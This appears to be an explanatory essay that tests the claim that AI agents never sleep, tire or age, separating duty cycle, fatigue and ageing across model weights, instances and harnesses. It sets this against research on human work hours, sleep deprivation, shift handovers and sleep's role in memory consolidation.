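# Continuous operation of AI systems without sleep, fatigue or ageing

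## What does it mean to say that AI systems never sleep, tire or age?

People sleep every night, tire during the working day and lose ability as they grow old. Computers appear to do none of this, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) give this as one reason a machine with human abilities would get more done than a human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that brains "become fatigued after a few hours of work" and begin to "permanently decay after a few decades of subjective time". He says that microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculating, have neither limitation.

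He gives the matter one sentence, but gives the speed of computing elements a full paragraph with figures (200 Hz for a neuron, 2 GHz for a chip). AI Impacts' web page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. The one sentence is in the last of five hardware advantages, headed "Reliability, lifespan, sensors, etc.", between a remark on noisy neurons and the idea of adding millions of sensors. Five software advantages follow.

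The idea is older than electronic computers. Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has banned machinery, includes a treatise warning against the growing powers of machines. The treatise's fictional author complains that the machine is brisk when the man is weary, and that "it needs no slumber, when man must sleep or drop". His examples are calculating engines and looms. The passage makes no claim about age, perhaps because mill owners of the time knew that looms wear out.

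*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) catalogues what digital minds could do better than people, but it hardly covers rest. It lists processing speed, parallel processing and memory under hardware, and mentions neither sleep nor ageing. It mentions mental fatigue once, alongside procrastination, boredom and burnout, in a passage on motivations that a digital mind could alter. There Sotala takes two remedies from Carl Shulman, who wrote about "uploads", human minds copied into software. One is to copy the upload while it is rested, delete it when it begins to tire, and start the rested copy again. The other is to edit out the neural effects of fatigue.

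Both remedies assume that a mind running on a chip can get tired. A faithful upload would reproduce human fatigue even if the processor running it never tired. So Bostrom's sentence can be true of microprocessors without settling whether the minds that run on them get tired.

Later statements are just as brief. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that physics permits geniuses "that never need to sleep or eat". This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and present systems could fall well short of it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario, human researchers at an AI company take shifts around the clock because "the AIs never sleep or rest", and wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. Working through the night adds only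 about eight hours of work, so the rest of that progress has to come from the hundreds of thousands of fast copies that the company runs in the story.

### Hours, fatigue and ageing

The familiar phrase joins three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that AI systems have a much higher *duty cycle* than people, perhaps close to 100 percent. The duty cycle of a worker or a system is the share of calendar time in which it does useful work. Someone with a forty-hour week has a duty cycle of 40/168, or about 24 percent, before holidays and sick days. Only useful work counts, so a program that spends eight hours overnight retrying the same broken command adds nothing to its duty cycle.

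*Fatigue* is a fall in performance that grows with time since the last rest and goes away after rest. A driver who makes more mistakes in the tenth hour but drives normally the next morning was fatigued. Mistakes caused by failing eyesight are not fatigue, because rest doesn't reverse them. This definition doesn't mention muscles, sleep or the feeling of tiredness, so one can ask whether a machine becomes fatigued, as long as it has some equivalent of rest. For an AI system, the obvious equivalent is a *reset*, which ends the current run and resumes from a summary, files or a saved state.

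By this standard, even a web server that slows down until someone restarts it would count as tired. That seems right if the question is how much work gets done, since the slowdown and the restarts reduce output whatever causes them. The remedies can still differ enormously. A restart might take seconds, while a night's sleep takes eight hours, but a restart might also discard something that the next stretch of work needed.

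*Ageing* is a lasting decline with time or use that rest does not reverse. The definition includes use because calendar time may be the wrong measure of ageing for a machine. Bostrom similarly ties the decay of brains to "subjective time", which is time as the mind experiences it.

Let *q*(*s*, *a*) be the rate at which a system does good work when *s* hours have passed since its last rest and its age is *a*. Fatigue means that *q* falls as *s* grows. Ageing means that *q*(0, *a*), the rate straight after a rest, falls as *a* grows. Over a calendar period *T*, total output is *D* × *T* × the average of *q* over the hours worked, where the duty cycle *D* is the fraction of the period spent working. A lamp that burns all year has a duty cycle of 100 percent and no fatigue, but it eventually fails permanently. An AI system that never gets worse but waits sixteen hours a day for a person's approval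 has no fatigue but gains few working hours. Even a 100 percent duty cycle increases total output without improving any single piece of work, so the value of the extra hours has to be estimated separately.

### Four things that "the AI" can mean

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a week to move its billing software from an old programming language to a new one. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as running code and editing files, as well as produce text. The agent starts on Monday morning and works through the weekend. It is surprisingly hard to say what keeps going all week.

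The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer sets them during training, and they normally stay unchanged while the model is in use, so Sunday's weights are identical to Monday's. Philosophers have had to separate the same layers when asking where in such a system a mind might be, if it has one at all. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the model as the abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. They report the philosopher David Chalmers's objection to treating the model as an individual, which is that it does not change over time, whereas its running copies change during a conversation. This lack of change also makes the model look tireless. A function cannot tire, any more than a multiplication table can, but it also cannot do any work by itself. And because the weights stay fixed, whatever the agent found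 out on Tuesday about the company's tax rules has to be stored somewhere else if it is to be available on Sunday.

An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own context, which consists of the instructions, the code it has read, the test results and its own earlier text. This context must fit into the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Unlike the weights, an instance changes with every step. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, the model computes and stores "keys", which work like index entries, and "values", which hold the information itself. To produce the next token, it matches a query against the stored keys and draws on the values that fit. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is less than a twentieth the size of the leading systems,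 predicting token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, because each of the 80 layers has 8 attention heads (the units that do the matching) and each head links to 100 earlier positions. When the billing job is 100,000 tokens long, the same calculation gives 64 million links.

So late in the job, the instance is processing very different input from what it had on Monday morning, and its fixed weights do not guarantee that it will do so equally well. An instance that sits idle overnight takes in no new text, so for this purpose "time since the last rest" is measured in tokens rather than hours. The context window can also fill up. In a blog post, *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani expects that no context window now on the field's roadmap will hold a 24-hour run, let alone a week's.

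The *harness* is the software around the model that determines when it runs, what it reads and which tools it may use. A model by itself produces some text and stops. The harness calls it again, carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results. When the billing job outgrows one context window, the harness also has to hand it over to a new instance. *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares this to a software project with engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. One method of handover is *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which details the later steps will need, so the company's hosted service also keeps a permanent log of every event outside the context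 window.

The same engineers describe an earlier design in which the log, the harness and the workspace where the agent ran its code all shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped network packet or a failed container. Now that they have separated the parts, a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event, and when a container fails, the model receives an error message and can request another. A harness can also cause errors without crashing. If Wednesday's summary leaves out one tax rule, Thursday's instance may rewrite the invoices incorrectly even though the weights, chips and harness all run as designed.

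In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. This view suits a job like the billing project. Beckmann and Butlin describe such a thread as a sequence of instances, each of which takes over the context from the one before, though they think the single instance is the better candidate for a mind. On their description, the agent that works all week is many instances working in turn, and "it never rests" becomes a claim about how well each instance passes its context to the next.

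The level underneath consists of the *hardware*, meaning the chips, memory and cabling of a data centre, and the *service* through which the company rents the model. Bostrom's sentence belongs at this level. No particular chip does the billing job. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from Chalmers, a service may send successive steps of one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California. A single chip may also handle many conversations at once. A processor that breaks on Friday therefore need not end the project. The project can also stop when the processors are working, because the service is overloaded or offline or the customer has reached a usage limit. How often such failures happen has to be measured.

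### What would count as evidence

Calculating the duty cycle requires timestamps that show how many of the 168 hours in the billing week went into work kept in the finished program. Hours spent waiting for a person's decision or for a server are excluded, as are hours of work that someone later had to throw away. A share well above 24 percent would support the claim. Long idle stretches would weaken it, and so would a need for regular periods in which the system takes on nothing new and processes what it has stored. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a feature called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory on a schedule. It would lower the duty cycle only if the agent had to stop work for it.

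A higher error rate on Saturday than on Monday does not establish fatigue, because by Saturday the easy files are finished and the harder ones remain. A better test gives the same task to Saturday's long-running instance, to a fresh instance with the same files, and to the long-running instance after a reset. If the long-running instance does worse than the fresh one and the reset closes the gap, the agent has fatigue in the sense defined above. Equal performance from all three over many tasks would support the claim that the agent does not tire. If all three do badly, the problem may lie in a week's worth of shortcuts and half-finished changes in the files, which a reset would not fix.

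The simplest test for ageing is to run the same weights on the same problems a year apart. Customers of a commercial service may be unable to do this, because the provider may have replaced the model without changing its name, and any fall in scores would then come from comparing different weights. A steady score on old problems would not rule out ageing either. If a programming language changes its standard libraries, an agent's code becomes less suitable for current use even though its weights have not changed. Some people would call that obsolescence and reserve "ageing" for things that wear out, but it is still a lasting decline at the job, so anyone who reports such a decline has to specify where it occurs. Harnesses can also go out of date. Anthropic's engineers write that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve.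 For chips, the more familiar question is whether their failure rate rises with years of service.

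## What do rest, fatigue and ageing cost human workers?

The average worker in the United States worked 1,796 hours in 2024, or 20.5 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. This figure is from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table published by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training using data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the same table, Germans worked 1,331 hours (15 percent of the year), Britons 1,512 (17 percent) and Mexicans 2,193 (25 percent). The averages include part-timers, and countries collect the data differently, so the gap between Germany and Mexico is approximate. The downward trend is more reliable. Japanese workers averaged 2,093 hours in 1985 and 1,617 in 2024, and according to the OECD, hours per worker across its member countries were still falling by about a quarter of a percent a year between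 2023 and 2025.

Sickness accounts for little of this time. The UK's Office for National Statistics, in *Sickness absence in the UK labour market* (2026), estimates that workers lost 2.0 percent of their working hours to illness and injury in 2025. That is 4.4 days each, or 33 hours at 7.5 hours a day. Without this absence, the average British duty cycle would rise from about 17.3 to 17.6 percent. The annual hours above already exclude sick leave, along with public holidays, annual leave and parental leave, as the OECD's *Hours worked* explains, so it should not be subtracted again. The official absence rate does not count people who turn up ill and get little done. According to Lancaster University's *UK sickness absence levels stabilise*, research by its Work Foundation found that 67 percent of workers had gone to work sick when they felt they should have taken time off.

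Sleep accounts for less than half of the time people spend away from work, so most of the extra hours a machine could work come from having no other activities. Eight hours of sleep a night comes to 2,920 hours a year, a third of the total. An American worker's job and sleep together leave about 4,000 hours, nearly half the year, for meals, children, commuting, weekends and everything else. If the same worker stopped needing sleep and divided the extra time between work and other activities in the usual proportion, they would still work only about 31 percent of the hours in the year.

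### Sleeping less

Sleeping less to gain working hours can impair cognitive performance. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. They randomly assigned some to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while a separate group went three nights without sleep. The four-hour and six-hour groups got progressively worse at every cognitive task over the two weeks.

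One of the measures was the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches for a signal and presses a button as soon as it appears. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a company that sells scheduling software, reports the results by group. After two weeks, people with six hours in bed lapsed about as often as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and people with four hours lapsed about as often as those who had missed two. The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The experiment's abstract mentions only the larger figure ("up to 2 nights") and applies it to six hours or less, so readers could easily think six-hour nights are worse than they are.

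Van Dongen and his colleagues fitted a simple model to all four conditions. Lapses rose almost linearly with the total time a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours at a stretch. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, 2.16 hours over that limit, which adds up to about 30 excess hours over 14 days. Someone who sleeps four hours a night accumulates about 58. Missing one night and staying up until the next bedtime means 40 hours awake, or about 24 excess hours, and missing two nights means about 48 excess hours. The model therefore predicts somewhat more lapses after two weeks of six-hour nights than after one missed night, and somewhat more after two weeks of four-hour nights than after two missed nights. This roughly matches the test results.

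On this model, sleeping six hours a night instead of eight for two weeks adds 28 waking hours but leaves people about as inattentive at the end as after a sleepless night. The extra hours are not worth the lost attention, but it is easy to make this mistake by accident because the participants mostly failed to notice their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first days and then barely changed, while their performance kept falling.

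The groups were small, with 9 to 13 people each, and only 6 of the 48 participants were women. According to Soon, the limit of 15.84 hours varied between individuals with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about three and a half hours. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that vulnerability to sleep loss behaves like a stable trait, so some people can probably sleep less with little impairment.

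In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, a 2003 study from a second laboratory, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. The three-hour group's performance declined steadily. The five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed down at first but then seemed to settle at a lower level, whereas performance in the longer experiment had not levelled off. Three further nights of eight hours did not return these two groups to their starting level.

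This slow recovery complicates the definition of fatigue as a fall in performance that rest reverses. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, Banks and colleagues restricted 142 adults to four hours in bed for five nights, then gave each of them one recovery night of between zero and ten hours. The review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* reports that the speed of mental work improved with a longer recovery night, but sustained attention did not follow the same pattern. Time since the last rest is therefore too simple a measure of human fatigue. How well someone works on Monday morning depends on the whole previous week's sleep, and a night in bed is a much less complete reset than restarting a program.

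### Attention suffers more than reasoning

To find out which abilities sleep loss damages, Lim and Dinges (2010) did a meta-analysis, pooling the results of many experiments on a total of 1,533 people who had stayed awake for roughly one to two days. The largest effects were on simple attention, where lapses increased by 0.76 standard deviations and responses slowed by 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves an average person down to about the bottom quarter of rested people. More complex attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it) declined moderately. The loss of accuracy in reasoning was not statistically significant.

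Lim and Dinges had few studies of reasoning and note that they may have lacked the statistical power to detect an effect, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is unaffected by a sleepless night. The findings of those studies also varied widely. One experiment with 16 people, by Linde and Bergström, found that sleepless participants did 0.92 standard deviations worse on Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles that involve picking the missing piece of a pattern. A later one with 24 people, with Linde again as lead author, found that sleepless participants did slightly better. A third, with 76 people and a different test of logic, found no difference.

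Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, pool studies which suggest that sleep loss also impairs memory for new material. They note that the tasks used to test attention are often repetitive and monotonous, which makes them well suited to detecting harm. A sleepless engineer working on an interesting bug might do better than the laboratory results imply. But many jobs include long, dull stretches in which a single lapse can do harm, such as driving, watching a monitor or checking doses, and the laboratory tasks seem a fair test for those.

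### Tiring within a shift

Being awake through an ordinary day does not seem to impair people much if they have slept enough. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* compares ways of dividing up a short night's sleep and included a control group that spent eight hours in bed. The control group's performance stayed largely stable over the following 16 waking hours.

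People get worse at a task when they keep doing it without a break, which psychologists call the time-on-task effect. The decline starts within minutes, hours before anyone needs to sleep, and a short break or a change of task relieves much of it. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people follow a pointer that ticked around a blank dial and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They began to miss noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour, as he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

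Tiredness from lost sleep and tiredness from a long task may add to each other. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* follows 32 volunteers over seven weeks, at home and in a laboratory, to test whether people tire faster during a long task on Friday, after a week of building up sleep debt. Regular afternoon naps helped. The tests took place on the mornings after the naps, so the benefit lasted at least overnight.

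The effect on weekly output is harder to measure, because people who work long hours usually differ from people who don't. John Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015) analyses records of British munition workers in the First World War, most of them women, whose output investigators had counted piece by piece. Their hours rose and fell with the army's need for shells, so the fittest workers are less likely to have simply chosen the longest weeks. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and a 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour week.

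The last 14 hours therefore added almost no output. This was repetitive physical work, and the turning point for a programmer or an accountant could be higher or lower. Still, the result shows why one cannot estimate a tireless worker's value by multiplying a person's average hourly output by the extra hours. The person's hourly output would have collapsed long before then, while a worker who did not tire would gain more output from a 70-hour week than people do.

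### Why does mental work tire people?

Hard exertion changes a muscle's chemistry. It is much less clear what a day of working on spreadsheets changes in a person, and psychologists disagree about whether it uses up any mental resource.

The oldest of the current theories treats self-control as a limited resource. In *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998), Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of radishes and freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Students who were supposed to eat only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten biscuits kept trying for about 19. The researchers proposed that resisting the biscuits had used up something that the puzzle also required. Hundreds of similar experiments followed, but in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), Hagger and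 colleagues had 23 laboratories try to reproduce the effect with a computer task, and the average effect was close to zero. Defenders of the theory object that the computer task was too mild to deplete anyone. They may be right, but the theory still lacks a good account of what the resource is or how much work uses it up.

Wiehler and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, propose nearly the opposite, that something builds up. They had people spend about six hours on either a hard or an easy version of the same mental tasks and measured chemicals in their brains with a scanner. In the hard group, they found signs that glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another, had accumulated in a part of the prefrontal cortex that is important for deliberate control. This group also shifted towards choosing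 rewards that came quickly or took little effort. They suggest that the build-up makes further control harder, so the brain uses less of it, and that rest clears the excess. But the evidence is a correlation in a small group, and the glutamate could be a by-product of hard mental work rather than the cause of the change in people's choices.

A third view treats tiredness as a nudge to switch tasks, which doesn't require anything to run out or build up. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) starts from the fact that a mind can do only a few demanding things at once, so working on a spreadsheet means not doing something else. It proposes that the feeling of effort is the brain's running estimate of what that something else is worth. This explains why someone too tired to do their accounts at nine in the evening can play chess until midnight.

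The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict when the reward for a task rises. If tiredness is only a signal about the value of doing something else, a large enough reward should restore a tired person's performance for as long as the reward lasts. If a substance has built up in the brain, a reward might increase effort for a while, but full performance should return only with rest. Both accounts could be partly true, since a build-up of by-products would be a good reason for the brain to require a larger reward for further effort. I don't think anyone has settled this.

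### Ageing and the length of a career

Rest eventually reverses fatigue, but it doesn't reverse ageing. People are usually said to get slower from early adulthood while their knowledge keeps growing. Timothy Salthouse argues in *When does age-related cognitive decline begin?* (2009) that speed, reasoning and memory start to decline in healthy, educated people in their twenties and thirties. Vocabulary and general knowledge remain stable or improve until at least the fifties.

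Estimates of when the decline starts depend heavily on the study design. Cross-sectional studies, which test people of different ages in the same year, tend to find early decline, but their older and younger participants also differ in schooling, nutrition and familiarity with tests. Longitudinal studies avoid this problem by retesting the same people as they grow older. The best known is the Seattle Longitudinal Study, which K. Warner Schaie began in 1956, with retests every seven years. It found that most abilities stay fairly level until about 60, although speed declines earlier.

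Longitudinal studies, however, understate decline, because people do better on a test they have taken before and those in poor health tend to drop out. Salthouse thinks practice explains much of the disagreement with cross-sectional studies. The true decline probably lies between the two estimates.

Von Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, analysed response times from more than a million people who had taken an online test. Responses slowed from the twenties onwards, but when the researchers used a mathematical model to separate the parts of a response, they attributed most of the early slowing to greater caution and slower movement. The speed at which people processed information fell markedly only after about 60. This result is cross-sectional, so the objections above apply to it too.

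In most jobs, then, ageing reduces output only slightly in any one year of a career. Older workers are off sick more often, but the Office for National Statistics puts absence at 3.3 percent of hours even for those aged 65 and over, against 1.3 percent for those aged 16 to 24. More working time is lost because careers are short. Someone who starts work at 25, retires at 65, lives to 80 and works 1,796 hours a year during their career spends about 72,000 of their 700,000 hours working, or a tenth of their lifetime. The first 25 years go largely into growing up and learning, and a surgeon or a physicist may need several more before working independently. Most of what workers have learned leaves with them when they retire. They can write some of it down and teach some of it to a successor, who still needs years to absorb it.

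### Working in shifts

Organisations can still run all night, because the limits on hours apply to each individual and an employer can pay for more people. Hospitals, power stations and steelworks did so long before language models existed. At 1,796 hours a year per person, keeping one post staffed around the clock takes just under five people.

The arrangement has two drawbacks besides the wages. The first is that people work less well at night. Someone who gets up at eight in the morning and starts a night shift that evening has been awake for 21 hours by five the next morning. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, participants who had stayed up that long were less vigilant and processed information more slowly, partly from lack of sleep and partly because the body's drive to sleep is strongest in the early morning.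 Sleeping during the day before the shift would help more with the lack of sleep than with the effect of the body clock.

Rest also makes handovers necessary, and details can be lost when one person tells the next what is going on. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because a forgotten detail about a patient can cause visible harm. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospital training programmes in North America. They counted errors for six months, trained the junior doctors in a standard way of handing over patients, and then counted for another six months, covering 10,740 admissions in all. The method is called I-PASS, for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor coming on duty repeats the main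 points back.

Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries to patients fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group of hospitals, so other improvements could account for some of the change. However, injuries that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if the handovers made the difference.

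The figures don't measure the total number of errors caused by handovers, since even a good handover loses some information. They do suggest that ordinary handovers were losing a lot, and that a simple routine could recover part of it. A hospital ward is also a favourable setting for handovers, because much of what the next doctor needs is already in the patient's notes. A mathematician halfway through a proof has much less written down, and a colleague taking over for the night might spend most of the shift working out what the first one had been thinking.

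## Why do brains sleep, and what does sleep do for memory?

Biologists have found sleep in almost every animal they have studied closely. A sleeping animal can't look for food and is slow to notice predators, so sleep presumably brings benefits that outweigh these disadvantages. Most of the benefits researchers have proposed involve storing memories or maintaining cells. A machine has no cells to maintain, but if it learns, it has to store what it has learned, so it might still need what sleep does for memory.

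### How a memory becomes lasting

*Consolidation* turns new, fragile memories into lasting ones. Active systems consolidation, the leading account of how sleep contributes to this process, involves two parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep inside each half of the brain, can store an event after a single experience. The neocortex, the folded outer layer, changes more slowly and holds knowledge built up from many experiences.

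In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that a single memory store could not do well at both recording new experiences quickly and building general knowledge. For example, a child who knows that birds fly might see a penguin. If the connections that hold her general knowledge changed a lot at once, the penguin could disrupt what she knows about robins, but if they changed only slightly, she might not remember the penguin the next day. With two stores, the hippocampus can record the penguin immediately, and the neocortex can gradually fit it in among the other birds.

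Researchers think much of this gradual learning happens in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, which is most common early in the night. Suppose someone learns their way around an unfamiliar hospital. As they walk, neurons in the hippocampus fire in a sequence that matches the route. That night the same neurons fire again in roughly the same order, but much faster. This is called *replay*. Replay also activates the neurons in the cortex that were active during the walk, and each repetition strengthens the connections among them. Eventually the person can find the right ward while relying less on the hippocampus.

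The process seems to depend on the timing of three brain rhythms, described in *Slow-wave sleep as a key player in offline memory processing* (Keeble, Monaghan and colleagues, 2025). Slow oscillations are waves lasting one or two seconds, during which large groups of cortical neurons switch between silent and active states. The active state prompts the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to produce a spindle, a brief burst of activity at 11 to 16 cycles a second. Ripples are faster bursts in the hippocampus, at 110 to 180 cycles a second. They tend to occur in the troughs of a spindle, and replay often accompanies them. Because of this timing, a replayed memory reaches the cortex when the neurons there are active and their connections can change most easily.

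Memory consolidation is more complicated than the transfer from the hippocampus to the cortex that textbooks often describe. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, describe a 2017 experiment by Kitamura and colleagues on mice that had learned to fear a place. Cells for the memory formed in the front of the cortex on the day of learning, but matured later with the help of signals from the hippocampus and other regions. The hippocampus can also stay involved in recalling old memories.

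### Interrupting replay

The best evidence that ripples help memory, rather than merely accompanying it, comes from rats. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) trained rats to find food in a maze with eight arms. While the rats slept afterwards, the researchers detected each ripple as it began and disrupted it with an electrical pulse. Control rats received pulses outside the ripples, so any general harm from the pulses would have affected both groups. The rats with disrupted ripples learned more slowly and consistently did worse. A 2018 review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, calls the link between replay and memory "compelling, albeit incomplete". One gap is that a pulse disrupts the whole ripple, so researchers have to presume it also stops the replay.

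Ripples may also help new memories fit in with old ones. Rats that already know several paired associations can learn new ones unusually quickly. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026) reports that disrupting ripples while rats slept or rested after the new lesson interfered with this fast learning. The experiment used only four rats.

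Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, recorded from rats for about 12 hours after the rats had explored a new maze. Rats kept awake had at least as many ripples as sleeping rats but less replay, so a count of ripples can be a poor measure of replay. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, disrupted ripples in awake rats, and the rats remembered locations as well as before. Ripples may have different functions in waking and sleeping animals, or these tasks may not have needed them.

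Researchers can rarely place electrodes deep in a healthy person's brain, but they can try to prompt replay from outside. In *Odor Cues During Slow-Wave Sleep Prompt Declarative Memory Consolidation* (2007), Björn Rasch and colleagues had people learn the positions of pairs of cards while smelling roses. When the researchers released the smell again during slow-wave sleep, people later remembered about 97 percent of the positions, compared with 86 percent after a night without it. The smell did not help when people were awake or in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

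Most human studies only compare people's brain rhythms with their memory scores. In *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling*, Ng, Noh and Spencer (2025) pooled 297 results from 23 such studies. They found strong evidence that people remember more when their spindles peak at the right moment in the slow oscillation, but the link was tiny. The correlation was 0.07, so it accounts for about half a percent of the differences between people's scores. For recordings from the front of the head, the correlation was 0.12, or about one and a half percent. The link also weakened with age.

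Ng and colleagues conclude that this coupling is a general mechanism of memory consolidation. Their correlations can't establish that, but they don't count strongly against it, because a process can be essential to everyone and still explain few of the differences in memory between healthy people if it works well enough in nearly all of them. Scalp electrodes also can't reliably detect hippocampal ripples, so these studies measure only part of the proposed sequence. The experiments that disrupt ripples or prompt replay are better evidence for the theory.

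### Making room for new learning

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, who study sleep at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, give a different account of what sleep does for the brain. Their *synaptic homeostasis hypothesis*, set out at length in *Sleep and the Price of Plasticity* (2014), starts from the fact that learning strengthens synapses, the connections between neurons. If a brain strengthened synapses all day and never weakened them, it would use more and more energy and space, and learning anything new would become harder and harder.

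To see why learning would get harder, imagine a neuron that fires when its inputs add up to at least 10. Five synapses carry the smell of smoke, each with a strength of 2, so smoke makes the neuron fire. Another five carry the smell of toast, each with a strength of 1, so toast doesn't. Over a day of cooking, the smoke synapses grow to 3 and the toast synapses to 2. Toast now adds up to 10 as well, so the neuron fires for both smells and its firing no longer distinguishes smoke from toast.

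According to Tononi and Cirelli, sleep weakens synapses overall but spares those that were most strongly and consistently active. If the smoke synapses fall to 2.5 and the toast synapses to 1, the neuron again fires only for smoke, and more strongly than it did the previous morning. The brain has kept the useful part of the day's learning and recovered the capacity to learn more. Sleep is a good time to do this because the brain can compare new activity with old memories while little new information is coming in.

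Luisa de Vivo, Tononi, Cirelli and others tested the idea in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017). They measured nearly 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area of contact between neurons was about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after waking, though the largest synapses, about a fifth of the total, seemed not to shrink. The size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength, but measuring it required slicing the brain, so the study compared different mice rather than the same mice before and after sleep.

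This account seems to contradict active systems consolidation, in which sleep strengthens some connections. Both could be correct if sleep weakens most synapses and strengthens a few. Chen and colleagues describe evidence for overall weakening and for local strengthening, and suggest that the balance depends on the circumstances. Researchers still disagree about whether memories improve during sleep because their synapses grow stronger or because competing synapses grow weaker. A person could get the same score on a memory test the next morning in either case.

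### How much does a missed night matter?

If sleep consolidates memories, people should forget more when they don't sleep the night after learning something. If it also restores the capacity to learn, they should learn less after a night without sleep. Newbury and colleagues pooled experiments on sleep loss after learning, which covered 1,616 people, and before learning, which covered 927.

They express the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average scores of the rested and sleepless groups, measured in standard deviations. Suppose rested people remember an average of 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5. People who missed a night's sleep after learning (*g* = 0.277) would remember about 1.4 fewer words on average, and people who missed the night before (*g* = 0.621) would remember about 3.1 fewer. The table converts each result into a ranking, assuming that scores follow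 a bell curve. If missing sleep had no effect, the average sleepless person would outscore 50 out of 100 rested people.

| When people missed sleep | *g* | Out of 100 rested people, how many the average sleepless person beats |
|---|---|---|
| After learning | 0.277 | 39 |
| After learning, corrected for publication bias | 0.166 | 43 |
| After learning, with a test before any recovery sleep | 0.410 | 34 |
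| After learning, with a test after recovery sleep | 0.176 | 43 |
| Before learning | 0.621 | 27 |
| Before learning, corrected for publication bias | 0.463 | 32 |

The corrections allow for the likelihood that researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones. Newbury and colleagues estimated how many unfavourable results were missing, 12 for sleep loss after learning and 7 for sleep loss before it, and added them in. The method assumes that all the results are independent, but many came from the same experiments, so Newbury and colleagues call the adjusted figure preliminary.

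Even before correction, people who sleep the night after learning do only a little better on average than people who stay up, and the two groups' scores overlap heavily. Staying up harmed skills such as tapping a sequence with the fingers more (0.449) than memory for facts and events (0.218). The effect varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a fairly large harm to a small benefit from staying awake.

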